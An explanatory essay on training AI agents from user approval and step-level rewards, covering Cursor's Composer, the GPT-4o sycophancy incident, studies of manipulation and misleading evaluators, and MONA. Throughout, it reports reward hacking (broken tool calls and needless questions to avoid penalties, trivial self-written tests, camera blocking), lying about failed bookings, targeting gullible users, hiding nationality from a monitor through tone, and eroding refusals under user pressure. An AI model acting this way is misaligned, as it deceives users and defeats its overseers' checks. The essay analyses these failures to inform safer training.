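The programmers in *Echo* have to work with the final code, so they have a reason to get it right, but Dong, Liang and colleagues warn that it may still be a quick workaround. Users of a personal assistant may know less about a task than the agent does. The judge in *OpenClaw-RL* checks whether the user is satisfied, not whether the user is right, so a confident but mistaken correction changes the weights as much as a good one. If several people share the agent, the mistake changes it for all of them.

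Tool results can mislead in a similar way. If an agent deletes the wrong folder, it still gets +1 because the tool returns a success message, and it gets a negative score only if the user notices.

The judge's instructions count a repeated or rephrased request as negative feedback, with no exception for refusals of unsafe requests. A correct refusal therefore gets −1 if the user asks again, and giving in gets +1 if the user thanks the agent. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that models became more likely to comply with harmful requests when a user persisted, even without any training during the conversation. If the model is also trained during the conversation, the change could carry over into conversations with other users.

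Wang and colleagues did not test this, though one of their simulated users, a student, comes close to making a doubtful request. In the main description, the student wants homework that doesn't look as if AI wrote it, and the agent learns to provide it. However, the published instructions for that student forbid asking the agent to hide its help. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on users' reactions, includes a separate check that could help. A language model classifies each refused request as harmful or not, so the judgment of a refusal doesn't depend only on whether it annoyed the user.

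### Why a few bad lessons matter

The fewer corrections an agent needs to change its behaviour, the more each false correction affects it. For example, raising the probability of reading a file first from 20% to 80% means adding about 2.8 to its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). If ten equal corrections do this, each adds 0.28, and three false corrections of the same strength then lower the probability to 64%. If it takes 1,000 corrections, three false ones lower the probability by only about 0.1 percentage points.

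The share of false lessons also varies more in small batches. If 10% of all lessons are false, about 7% of batches of 16 will contain at least four false ones, a quarter of the batch. A batch of 1,600 would practically never contain that large a share.

Kongsilp's first nights are consistent with this. The 20 agents set up to learn from users' reactions had at most six lessons each on the first night. Seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended at 0 to 3 points. Of the other 13, the only one that ended below 28 points had never learned anything. Over two weeks, agents with a larger share of failures among their lessons generally did worse, with a rank correlation of −0.81 across 97 lives. The correlation is partly circular, because an agent that has collapsed produces mostly failures to learn from.

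Some bad feedback may be deliberate. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) found that standard RLHF was fairly robust to this, since about 5% of the annotations had to be malicious for the harm to survive both stages of training. One bad sample in a batch of 16 is 6% of a single update, which isn't directly comparable to 5% of a whole dataset, but a user who wants to influence a personal agent can supply most of its data. Wang and colleagues list misleading or malicious feedback as an unsolved problem, along with the private information that such training may store in the weights.

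Lower learning rates and larger batches would weaken good and bad lessons equally. Filters can remove obvious errors, but lessons that are accurate about the task may still make an agent less safe. Kongsilp recommends learning from a user's judgment only where the user can check the result, and adding verified outcomes where they exist. A company that trains on the usage of a large product can also wait until many people report the same mistake, but an agent that learns from one person has no other users' reports to compare.

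## Learning from the users of a deployed product

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models, trains those models on its users' reactions. It first tried this with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, and then with Composer, an agent that reads files, edits code and runs commands.

This kind of training rewards the agent for users' approval, even though people sometimes approve of wrong code or advice that hurts them.

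### A reward for keeping quiet

Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified version. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

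0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns not to make suggestions that would probably be wrong. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether the model can make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had to dismiss fewer. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from leaving out bad suggestions.

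### How Cursor updates Composer every five hours

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a company post from March 2026, describe a similar cycle for the agent:

1. Users work with the current version of Composer, and the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and turns them into reward signals.
3. The training procedure calculates new weights from the rewards.
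4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, the new version goes to users and the cycle starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. This keeps the training on-policy or nearly on-policy. According to Jackson and colleagues, training on older data would be harder and would make over-optimisation more likely.

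Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding environments. These reproduce a computer quite well, but they simulate users much less realistically. Agents may also behave differently in a simulation. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer 2 at Cursor, says the model can sometimes tell an environment is fake and then tries tricks to get a better reward.

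Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives two groups of users different versions of a product. The agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency, the time users wait for a response, fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, and the post gives no sample size, margin of error or number of updates. Latency doesn't measure the quality of the code, and an edit can persist because nobody has looked at it closely.

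Frequent releases make slow deterioration harder to detect. Suppose each update makes the agent 0.1% worse at something, too little for a test to detect. After 100 updates, or about three weeks, the loss is almost 10%. Comparing each version with a fixed older one would reveal this loss, which would be missed if each version were compared only with the previous one.

### Free feedback, used in bulk

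Cursor doesn't have to pay anyone to judge Composer's work. To illustrate the saving with invented numbers, suppose an interaction takes 50,000 tokens on average and an update uses 5 billion tokens, or 100,000 interactions. If judging each interaction took ten minutes, paid reviewers would need almost 17,000 hours for each update, and the next update would come five hours later.

The method avoids paying for human judgement, but it isn't data-efficient. Jackson and colleagues describe the reward as noisy even when the data are on-policy, and they need large batches to see progress, whereas *OpenClaw-RL*, which trains an assistant on one person's corrections, updates its weights after 16 samples. With the invented numbers above, a company with 1,000 interactions a day would wait more than three months for each update, so only a popular product can use Cursor's method.

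Cursor reports nothing about harmful actions during training. Composer tries out new behaviour in customers' real projects, and a faulty version that passes the tests can serve users for several hours before the next one replaces it. A programmer can usually undo a bad edit, but some commands are harder to reverse.

Composer currently receives feedback from users within about an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work alone for hours, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, because the user would judge a finished result. That result would depend on many more actions, which would make credit assignment harder.

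### Two ways around Composer's reward

Composer learned at least two ways to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. The first was to make a broken tool call on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded every example that contained a broken call, so those attempts never received a negative reward.

The policy gradient suggests how discarding broken calls can make them more common. Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and the agent succeeds at a certain kind of task 20% of the time. A genuine attempt then earns −0.6 on average, so training shifts probability from genuine attempts to other outputs. Training never penalizes broken calls, because the system discards them, so they gradually become more common. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and treating them as negative examples.

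The second problem was needless clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a question instead. Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, but Cursor chose the numbers so that the model would still make a suggestion when it was likely enough to be right. Composer's reward function had a quirk, which Jackson and colleagues do not describe, that kept the incentive to ask questions from ever reversing. The share of responses containing edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this in monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise it, though the post does not give the new formula.

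A simple penalty for questions would have taught Composer to guess when a request is ambiguous, but Cursor wants it to ask in those cases.

### Faults that users notice and faults they miss

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with real users but harder to get away with. In a simulation, an agent that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done, so they complain when the agent cheats, and each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

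The argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, a condition they state themselves. In both of their examples it did not. A programmer who gets a pointless question instead of a fix will probably notice, but Composer's reward did not penalize the question. With the broken tool calls, the system deleted the evidence before training. Users' annoyance could have helped only if it had affected the reward, and the company discovered the problem with the questions through monitoring.

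Cursor's argument works best for faults that show up quickly, such as a program that won't start. A security hole may go unnoticed for months. Until someone finds it, the insecure code counts as an edit that persisted, so a reward based on persistence would encourage more code like it.

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear instead of what is accurate, is also hard to notice. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices worked on problem-solving tasks with two chatbots, one much more sycophantic than the other. Only seven noticed a difference and described it in terms related to sycophancy. One of the others thought they had done worse with the more sycophantic chatbot because they had asked uninformed questions. The study was small, but users who blame themselves for a bad result have no reason to give the chatbot a thumbs-down.

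Some users notice the flattery and like it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy and found that about 10% expressed positive feelings about it. Such users would reward the behaviour even if they understood what the model was doing.

### How user approval changed GPT-4o

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, as well as flattering them.

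OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving the model's memory of past conversations and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company did not publish an experiment that separates their effects.

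A small calculation shows how an added signal can tip the balance. Suppose a model chooses between an honest answer and a flattering one, and the total reward is

r = (1 − w) · primary + w · approval

where w is the weight of the users' ratings. The honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on approval. The flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer then leads by 0.2 − 0.6w, so the flattering one wins once w exceeds one third. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and trains with a KL penalty of λ = 0.05, its final behaviour is as follows.

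| Weight of user approval | Lead of the honest answer | Probability of the honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.20 | 98% |
| 0.2 | +0.08 | 83% |
| 0.4 | −0.04 | 31% |
| 0.5 | −0.10 | 12% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a change that looks harmless alone can matter a lot in combination with another. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same kind of training objective mathematically. It defines sycophancy as endorsing a user's false belief when the prompt reveals that belief. This definition excludes mistakes the model would have made anyway.

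OpenAI's checks before the release gave mixed results. Its standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and in A/B tests the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who talk to each new model, said its behaviour felt slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no specific test for it. OpenAI relied on the positive results from users and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

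OpenAI's A/B test could hardly have settled the question, because it measured ratings, preferences between answers and usage patterns, which reflect the same kind of approval that the company had just added to the reward. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably also reward it in a test. Cursor's A/B test has a similar weakness, since persistent edits and dissatisfied messages also depend on what users notice. At OpenAI, a few experts noticed a problem that had not shown up in the ratings of many users.

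OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The company then announced several changes:

- problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even when A/B tests look good
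- tests for sycophancy become part of the release process
- hands-on testing gets more weight in the decision
- some updates go first to volunteers who want to give feedback

OpenAI also said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that people come to regret, but it won't help much if they never find out that the advice was bad or never stop enjoying the praise.

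### User reactions in a smaller role

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a paper from Meta, trained a reward model to predict whether a user would respond to an answer with a "Love" reaction. Meta combined this reward with others for helpfulness and safety, and the resulting model received 28% more Love reactions in a live A/B test. The increase shows that the training worked as designed, but not necessarily that the answers were better.

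*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model that plays characters in Meta's chat apps. The researchers trained models to predict several user reactions, including thumbs-up, written feedback and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. These signals stayed noisy despite extensive filtering, and the researchers consider how to use them effectively in reinforcement learning an open question.

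Nie and colleagues therefore used the preferences of trained annotators as the main reward. They kept only two of the predictors, for thumbs-up and for continuing the conversation, and used them to select good answers as training examples. Seven of the eight versions they tested on the public increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in what Meta calls breadth and 19.4% in depth. These numbers measure engagement, which was the project's stated goal, and don't show whether users were better off.

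### Models that target susceptible users

The GPT-4o update affected everyone, which is one reason OpenAI noticed the problem within days. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies a problem that would be harder to discover. The researchers trained models on approval from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful behaviour. The experiments predate the GPT-4o update and mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by today's standards that had already had safety training.

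The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), learns from single answers marked as good or bad, so it can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings directly. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, received ratings and trained on the best- and worst-rated conversations. Other language models played the users in four situations.

| Situation | What earned approval | What the model learned |
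|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-like conversation wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encouragement | To encourage the user, even with practical advice |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | News that the booking went through | To lie about the booking or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Advice after which the user goes ahead and has a good experience | To leave out the risks |
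| A user asks a political question that reveals their opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In the first experiments, all the simulated users could be won over in this way, which is unrealistic for the therapy conversations, so the researchers made only some users susceptible. Background information about each user suggested either that they were gullible and dependent on the chatbot or that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice.

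Being a small share of users doesn't protect the susceptible ones, because the model can distinguish them from the rest. It earns the most reward by treating each group differently, and behaving well towards the majority doesn't reduce its reward. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew its update, and 2% of them would be 10 million people.

This kind of targeting is also hard to detect with ordinary tests. If a model misbehaves with only 2% of users, its average score over all users changes by at most two percentage points. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and often found no change even in models trained entirely on susceptible users. In models trained with 2% susceptible users, they found no difference from the original model.

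### Why filtering bad feedback only partly worked

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety data into every round of training. Even when this made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. But it improved the model's results on standard safety tests, which would make the problem harder to detect.

The other remedy was a veto by another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which read each conversation and removed it from the training data if the model being trained had behaved harmfully. The researchers tried different instructions for the veto model and a version that rated harm from 1 to 5. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as negative examples, as Cursor did to fix the problem with broken tool calls. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best.

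Filtering out most of the harmful examples did not always stop the model from learning the behaviour. In the therapy and political conversations, the veto model recognised much of the harmful behaviour, but the trained model could still learn it from the borderline cases that got through. In the booking task, vetoes stopped the model from lying about reservations, but it learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by asking whether they wanted to go to New York in such weather. Users may never suspect that such a remark is covering up a failed tool call, whereas they would eventually discover a false reservation.

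Of the four tasks, booking is most like an agent's work, because the user sees only what the agent reports about its tools. A reward from the booking system would have exposed the lie immediately.

No real people took part in these experiments, and the researchers call their setup for decisions about things like smoking unrealistic. Training over conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and did not increase the harm much further. The GPT-4o update later showed that approval from real users can contribute to making a model more sycophantic, but OpenAI described a general change in behaviour, not one aimed at susceptible people.

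### Whether paid evaluators are harder to mislead

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training a model made its wrong answers more convincing to paid evaluators, even though such evaluators have instructions, some training and no personal stake in hearing that they are right. The model also usually knows nothing about them, so it can't adapt to an individual's weaknesses.

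They trained small models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. One was to answer a question about a long story and argue for the answer, and the other was to write a short program. Thirty-five people with experience in reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

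For the stories, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests available, which is similar to how the students checked code. The table shows rates before and after reinforcement learning.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
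|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. With two possible answers, an error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. The evaluators did not become careless, since they spent the full three minutes on the stories and slightly more time than before on the programs. The trained models supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read but more often passed the evaluators' own tests. In one example, a faulty program from the trained model passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set, while the original model's program passed 58% of the full set.

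Later work has cast doubt on the story results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, who also co-led the study of simulated users, examined the code. The code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens during training, although the stories averaged about 5,000. In 86 to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model saw none of the story. Under these conditions, training can only teach a model to give answers that sound right, whether or not they are.

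The three researchers then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no reward hacking. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but there was still no reward hacking, so the missing text alone does not explain the earlier reward hacking. They did not repeat the human evaluation or test the other reward model.

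Wen's group defended its design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts, and that withholding the story simulates evaluators who have no time to check it. A hurried evaluator may skip the source, but that doesn't explain why the model being trained should have to answer without it. The experiment still shows what can happen when neither the model nor its judge has the necessary information, but it is weak evidence about RLHF that gives them both the full text.

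The programming result has held up better. The critics found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They did not rerun the experiment, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The programming result is also the closest of the three to Composer's situation, because a programmer who tries two simple cases and then keeps the code rewards the agent for passing those two cases.

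## Rewarding each step by approval instead of by outcome

A coding agent that writes its own tests can earn a high score by making them easy to pass. Ordinary training encourages this, because the reward for passing the tests also reinforces the earlier decision to write easy ones. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed *MONA*, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", to prevent this. The agent learns from each step's immediate reward and from an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be, but not from later rewards.

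### Two objectives side by side

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy learns to choose the action aₜ in situation sₜ that maximises

r(sₜ, aₜ) + E[ Σ γ^(j−t) · r(sⱼ, aⱼ) ]

Here r is the reward for a single step, the sum runs over all later steps j until the end of the episode, and γ is a factor of at most 1 that discounts later rewards. The second term credits an action with everything the agent earns afterwards. MONA removes this term and maximises

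rᴵ(sₜ, aₜ) + rᴬ(sₜ, aₜ)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward, often zero until the task is finished, and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. The overseer estimates how much the action improves the agent's prospects, without seeing how the episode turns out.

In practice, the researchers cut each episode into single steps before the usual update, so the policy gradient becomes

∇J = E[ Σₜ (rₜ − b) · ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

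with rₜ = rᴵ + rᴬ for step t. Each action has its own score in place of the episode's total R. In the earlier example of an agent that fails because of its third tool call out of 80, the other 79 calls would no longer lose probability because of that mistake.

RLHF for a chatbot already comes close to rewarding each step by approval, since people usually rate each reply on its own. Rewarding approval differs most from rewarding outcomes for agents, whose early actions can change how they are scored later.

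### Why the preparation no longer pays

Suppose an agent writes tests and then a program, and its reward is the fraction of its own tests that the program passes. The overseer checks the tests but does not suspect a trick. The numbers in this example are invented.

| First step | Approval | Reward in the second step | Credit in ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
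| One trivial test, ten times | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial test because the easy points it brings in the second step outweigh its slightly lower approval. MONA favours the varied tests as long as the overseer finds them a little more useful than the trivial one. The overseer doesn't need to work out what the agent could do with a trivial test.

Farquhar and colleagues express this as a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if controlling it could raise the agent's score. In ordinary training, the agent has this incentive over all later situations and rewards. Under MONA, it has one only over the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward, and the approval. The agent can therefore still gain by making an action look better than it is.

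The theorem concerns what training rewards, so it does not guarantee good behaviour. An agent might happen to find a hack in which every step looks good to the overseer, or pursue a goal it learned elsewhere in its training.

### What each method reached in three environments

The researchers built three environments in which cheating takes at least two steps. Both methods received the same feedback on every step and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions, so any difference in the results comes from that change, not from better supervision.

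The first environment resembles the example above. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, wrote ten tests for a short programming problem and then a program to solve it. A fixed copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically repeated one trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged, while the MONA agent wrote a program that called Python's sorting function.

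In the loan environment, the agent summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. In the made-up data, the "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, and deciding by cash flow gave the same answer 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any hint of nationality in the summary.

Ordinary training taught the agent to convey nationality through tone. In one example, it described a Welsh teacher as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the same teacher was listed as English, with identical finances, it warned that she had very little disposable income. The monitor almost never reacted. Swapping the nationalities greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but did not affect the MONA agent's.

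In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in the tone. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. Removing the monitor would therefore probably not have made the agent's reasoning more open.

The third environment is a 4 × 4 grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in and collect the reward twice. Under the true objective, pushing in the second box cancels the reward for the first. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives exact rates for this environment, calculated from data that Farquhar and colleagues released.

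| Environment | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, then code | Higher training reward, lower score on separate, thorough tests | Lower training reward, higher score on those tests |
| Loan decisions | Near-perfect score, obtained by using nationality | About 70% correct, close to the best possible without nationality |
| Camera | Intended behaviour in 7.7% of cases, cheating in 91.5% | Intended behaviour in 99.9% of cases, no cheating |

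A developer who looked only at the training reward would have chosen the cheating agent every time.

MONA also removed cheating that an agent had already learned. An agent that started with a policy of always blocking the camera learned under MONA to push in a single box. This took about as many steps as learning the task from scratch.

The researchers used simple environments designed to make cheating likely. They told the coding agent to be a bad programmer, because the model was otherwise too good at such problems to improve. Both language-model tasks had only two steps. Another environment, in which two agents could collude in auctions, gave no clear result because ordinary training did not lead to stable collusion either.

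### Cheating within a single step

MONA does not prevent a hack that the agent can complete in one step. In the coding task, the agent sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long programs. Sycophancy is another example, since a flattering reply earns approval immediately. MONA would not have fixed the GPT-4o update or Composer's habit of asking needless questions.

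Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are easier to detect and usually less dangerous, because a single action gives the agent fewer ways to mislead the overseer or do damage. This depends on what counts as a step. A coding agent can write a long script and run it with one tool call, which packs hundreds of operations into one step. The researchers advise using the largest step that people can judge accurately, while keeping it well below the size that could do unacceptable harm.

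A developer can also let a few later rewards count. In the camera environment, this tended to improve performance, but it also made cheating more common. When the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, it could be trained with a longer horizon without learning to cheat. In a real task, nobody knows in advance how many steps the shortest hack takes.

### How well approval has to judge

In a podcast interview, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of the researchers, why the coding agent did not also write trivial tests under MONA. If the overseer rated tests only for correctness, a trivial test would score as well as a thorough one, so training would not discourage it. Lindner answered that the model would not be inclined to write trivial tests at first, and that training would not push it towards them. He also thought the automatic rater probably favoured thorough tests, even though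 its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The team did not test a rater that scored only correctness.

Lindner considers the imperfect rater realistic, because a person would also find ten identical tests odd. This seems plausible for the coding task, but it means MONA works only if preparing a hack looks at least slightly worse than honest work. If both look equally good, which one the agent does depends on its initial habits.

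Filan also raised an objection from a 2020 essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. An overseer who forecasts the value of an action has to imagine what will follow, and can get it wrong. For example, an overseer might read the first paragraph of a book, expect the book to sell well, and approve the paragraph without realising that the book will be propaganda for AI. MONA would then reward the first step of a long, harmful plan. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has a reason to influence the approval. They reply that training no longer rewards the agent for plans that only succeed later, and that most such plans look strange to people at the start.

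### Good plans that nobody foresees

In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol, now known as "Move 37", that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have given it a low score, so an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned to play it. Missing such moves would be a pure loss in Go, because the rules determine exactly who wins. When the reward may be wrong, a strategy that nobody understands could be either a discovery or a hack, and MONA gives up both.

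The agent can still become better than its overseer at carrying out a task. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the approval equals the future reward an expert would earn after each action, the trained policy does at least as well as the expert. If the approval reflects perfect play, the policy is optimal. Both results assume perfect optimisation and an overseer who can score every action accurately, which is hard for a person to do.

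The January 2025 MONA paper did not recommend the method for the systems of the time. It argued that developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct the reward. It made an exception for cases where even rare, hidden failures would be unacceptable and developers did not trust their monitor to catch them all.

### Fifty judgements in place of one

With MONA, a 50-step episode needs 50 judgements, whereas outcome-based training needs one. Judging a step may be quicker than judging the whole result. If each step takes 30 seconds to judge, an episode takes 25 minutes, instead of the ten minutes assumed earlier. The table applies this to the earlier training run of 512,000 episodes.

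| Share of episodes judged | Outcome scores | Hours | Step approvals | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 512,000 | 85,000 | 25.6 million | 213,000 |
| 1% | 5,120 | 850 | 256,000 | 2,100 |

The difference is greater for tasks that a program can check, because using an automatic test of the final result to approve earlier steps would mean rewarding those steps by outcome again.

Scoring each step makes credit assignment easier, so the agent may need fewer episodes, which could offset some of the extra work. Farquhar and colleagues did not measure this. An overseer can also give approval before an action runs, so the same judgement could be used to veto harmful actions, which MONA on its own does not stop during training.

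None of the experiments used human overseers. A language model rated the tests and loan summaries. In the camera environment, the researchers calculated approval from a policy that already solved the task as intended.

In *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah discussed with readers how the method might work for an agent that uses a computer. One reader worried that the agent would learn to impress its judges without getting anything done. The reply gave the example of booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on the menu instead of the booking page, but would then approve going back and clicking on the right link. The agent would be somewhat inefficient but not useless. The reply also recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each click to avoid such mistakes. Nobody in the discussion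 had tested this.

### Learned step rewards for agents

A process reward model is a model that scores each step, so people don't have to judge all of them. If people judged 20,000 steps at 30 seconds each, the work would take about 170 hours, and the model could then score the remaining millions. However, many of these models learn from outcomes and not from people's judgements of steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the reward for step k as

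rₖ = P(correct final answer | task, steps 1 to k)

This differs from approval in a way that matters for safety. If "correct" means passing the agent's own tests, writing a trivial test makes success almost certain, so that step gets a high score. The model would then reward the agent for preparing the hack, even if the agent were trained on only one step at a time.

Developers can estimate this probability by letting the agent continue from each step several times and counting the successes. This needs fewer human judgements but many more attempts. Eight continuations from each step of a 50-step episode add 9,800 steps, as many as in 196 complete episodes. Doing this for 5,120 episodes adds the equivalent of about a million episodes, twice as many as in the whole training run.

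*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes such estimates as unreliable, and infeasible for agents on long, complex tasks. According to the paper, earlier work mostly used them on fairly simple tasks with few turns. The paper instead derives an implicit reward for each step and tests it on agents that act over several turns. *AgentPRM* (2025) also develops process reward models for agents, which score steps by their promise and progress.

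*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes StepTool, in which a language model scores each tool call and its contribution to the task. This could come close to approval if the scoring model were not given the task's outcome. Training would also have to keep rewards for later calls from influencing earlier ones, because step-level scores alone did not prevent cheating in the MONA experiments. *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) similarly concludes that process rewards in general make training more reliable but require more computation and remain open to reward hacking.

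### How much approval can depend on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

| How the overseer rates an action | Consequence |
|---|---|
| By whether it would help the overseer finish the task personally | Very safe, but limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out |
| By predicting its usefulness if the agent continues | Still safe, because the overseer has to see why the action helps |
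| By asking a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| By finishing the task from that point and using the result | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| By letting the agent finish in a simulation | Close to ordinary training, except for hacks that the simulation cannot reproduce |
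| By letting the agent finish in the real environment | The same as ordinary training |

The fourth option was tested in the loan environment. A copy of the model, kept fixed during training, made the decision from the agent's summary, and the result served as approval for that summary. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the fixed copy to use nationality in its decision. Training one step at a time did not prevent this, because the approval already included the later reward.

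The protection can therefore fail well before approval becomes identical to the outcome. The experiment does not show exactly where it fails, or whether mixing a small amount of outcome data into human approval would be safe.

Heath began to study this in the camera environment with approval from simple learned classifiers. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did what the researchers intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. An agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to cheat, so this one may have avoided cheating just because it was poorly trained.

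Heath's method also relied on examples of the hack. One classifier predicted the intended behaviour, another predicted the hack, and the approval was the difference between the two. MONA is meant for hacks that nobody has identified, so a developer would have no examples for training the second classifier.

Heath reran the simplest version of the camera experiment but took the comparison between ordinary training and MONA from the released data. No independent group appears to have repeated the two language-model experiments, and the original team has moved on to other work.

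## Safety as a constraint on training

With a single reward, an agent can make up for harm by being useful. If an unsafe action loses the agent 5 points for harm but gains it 6 for usefulness, training still encourages the action. Constrained training instead scores harm separately and limits it, and the agent earns as much reward as it can within that limit.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) say they were the first to combine this idea with RLHF. Their models are long out of date, but later methods still build on their approach.

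### Separate labels for help and harm

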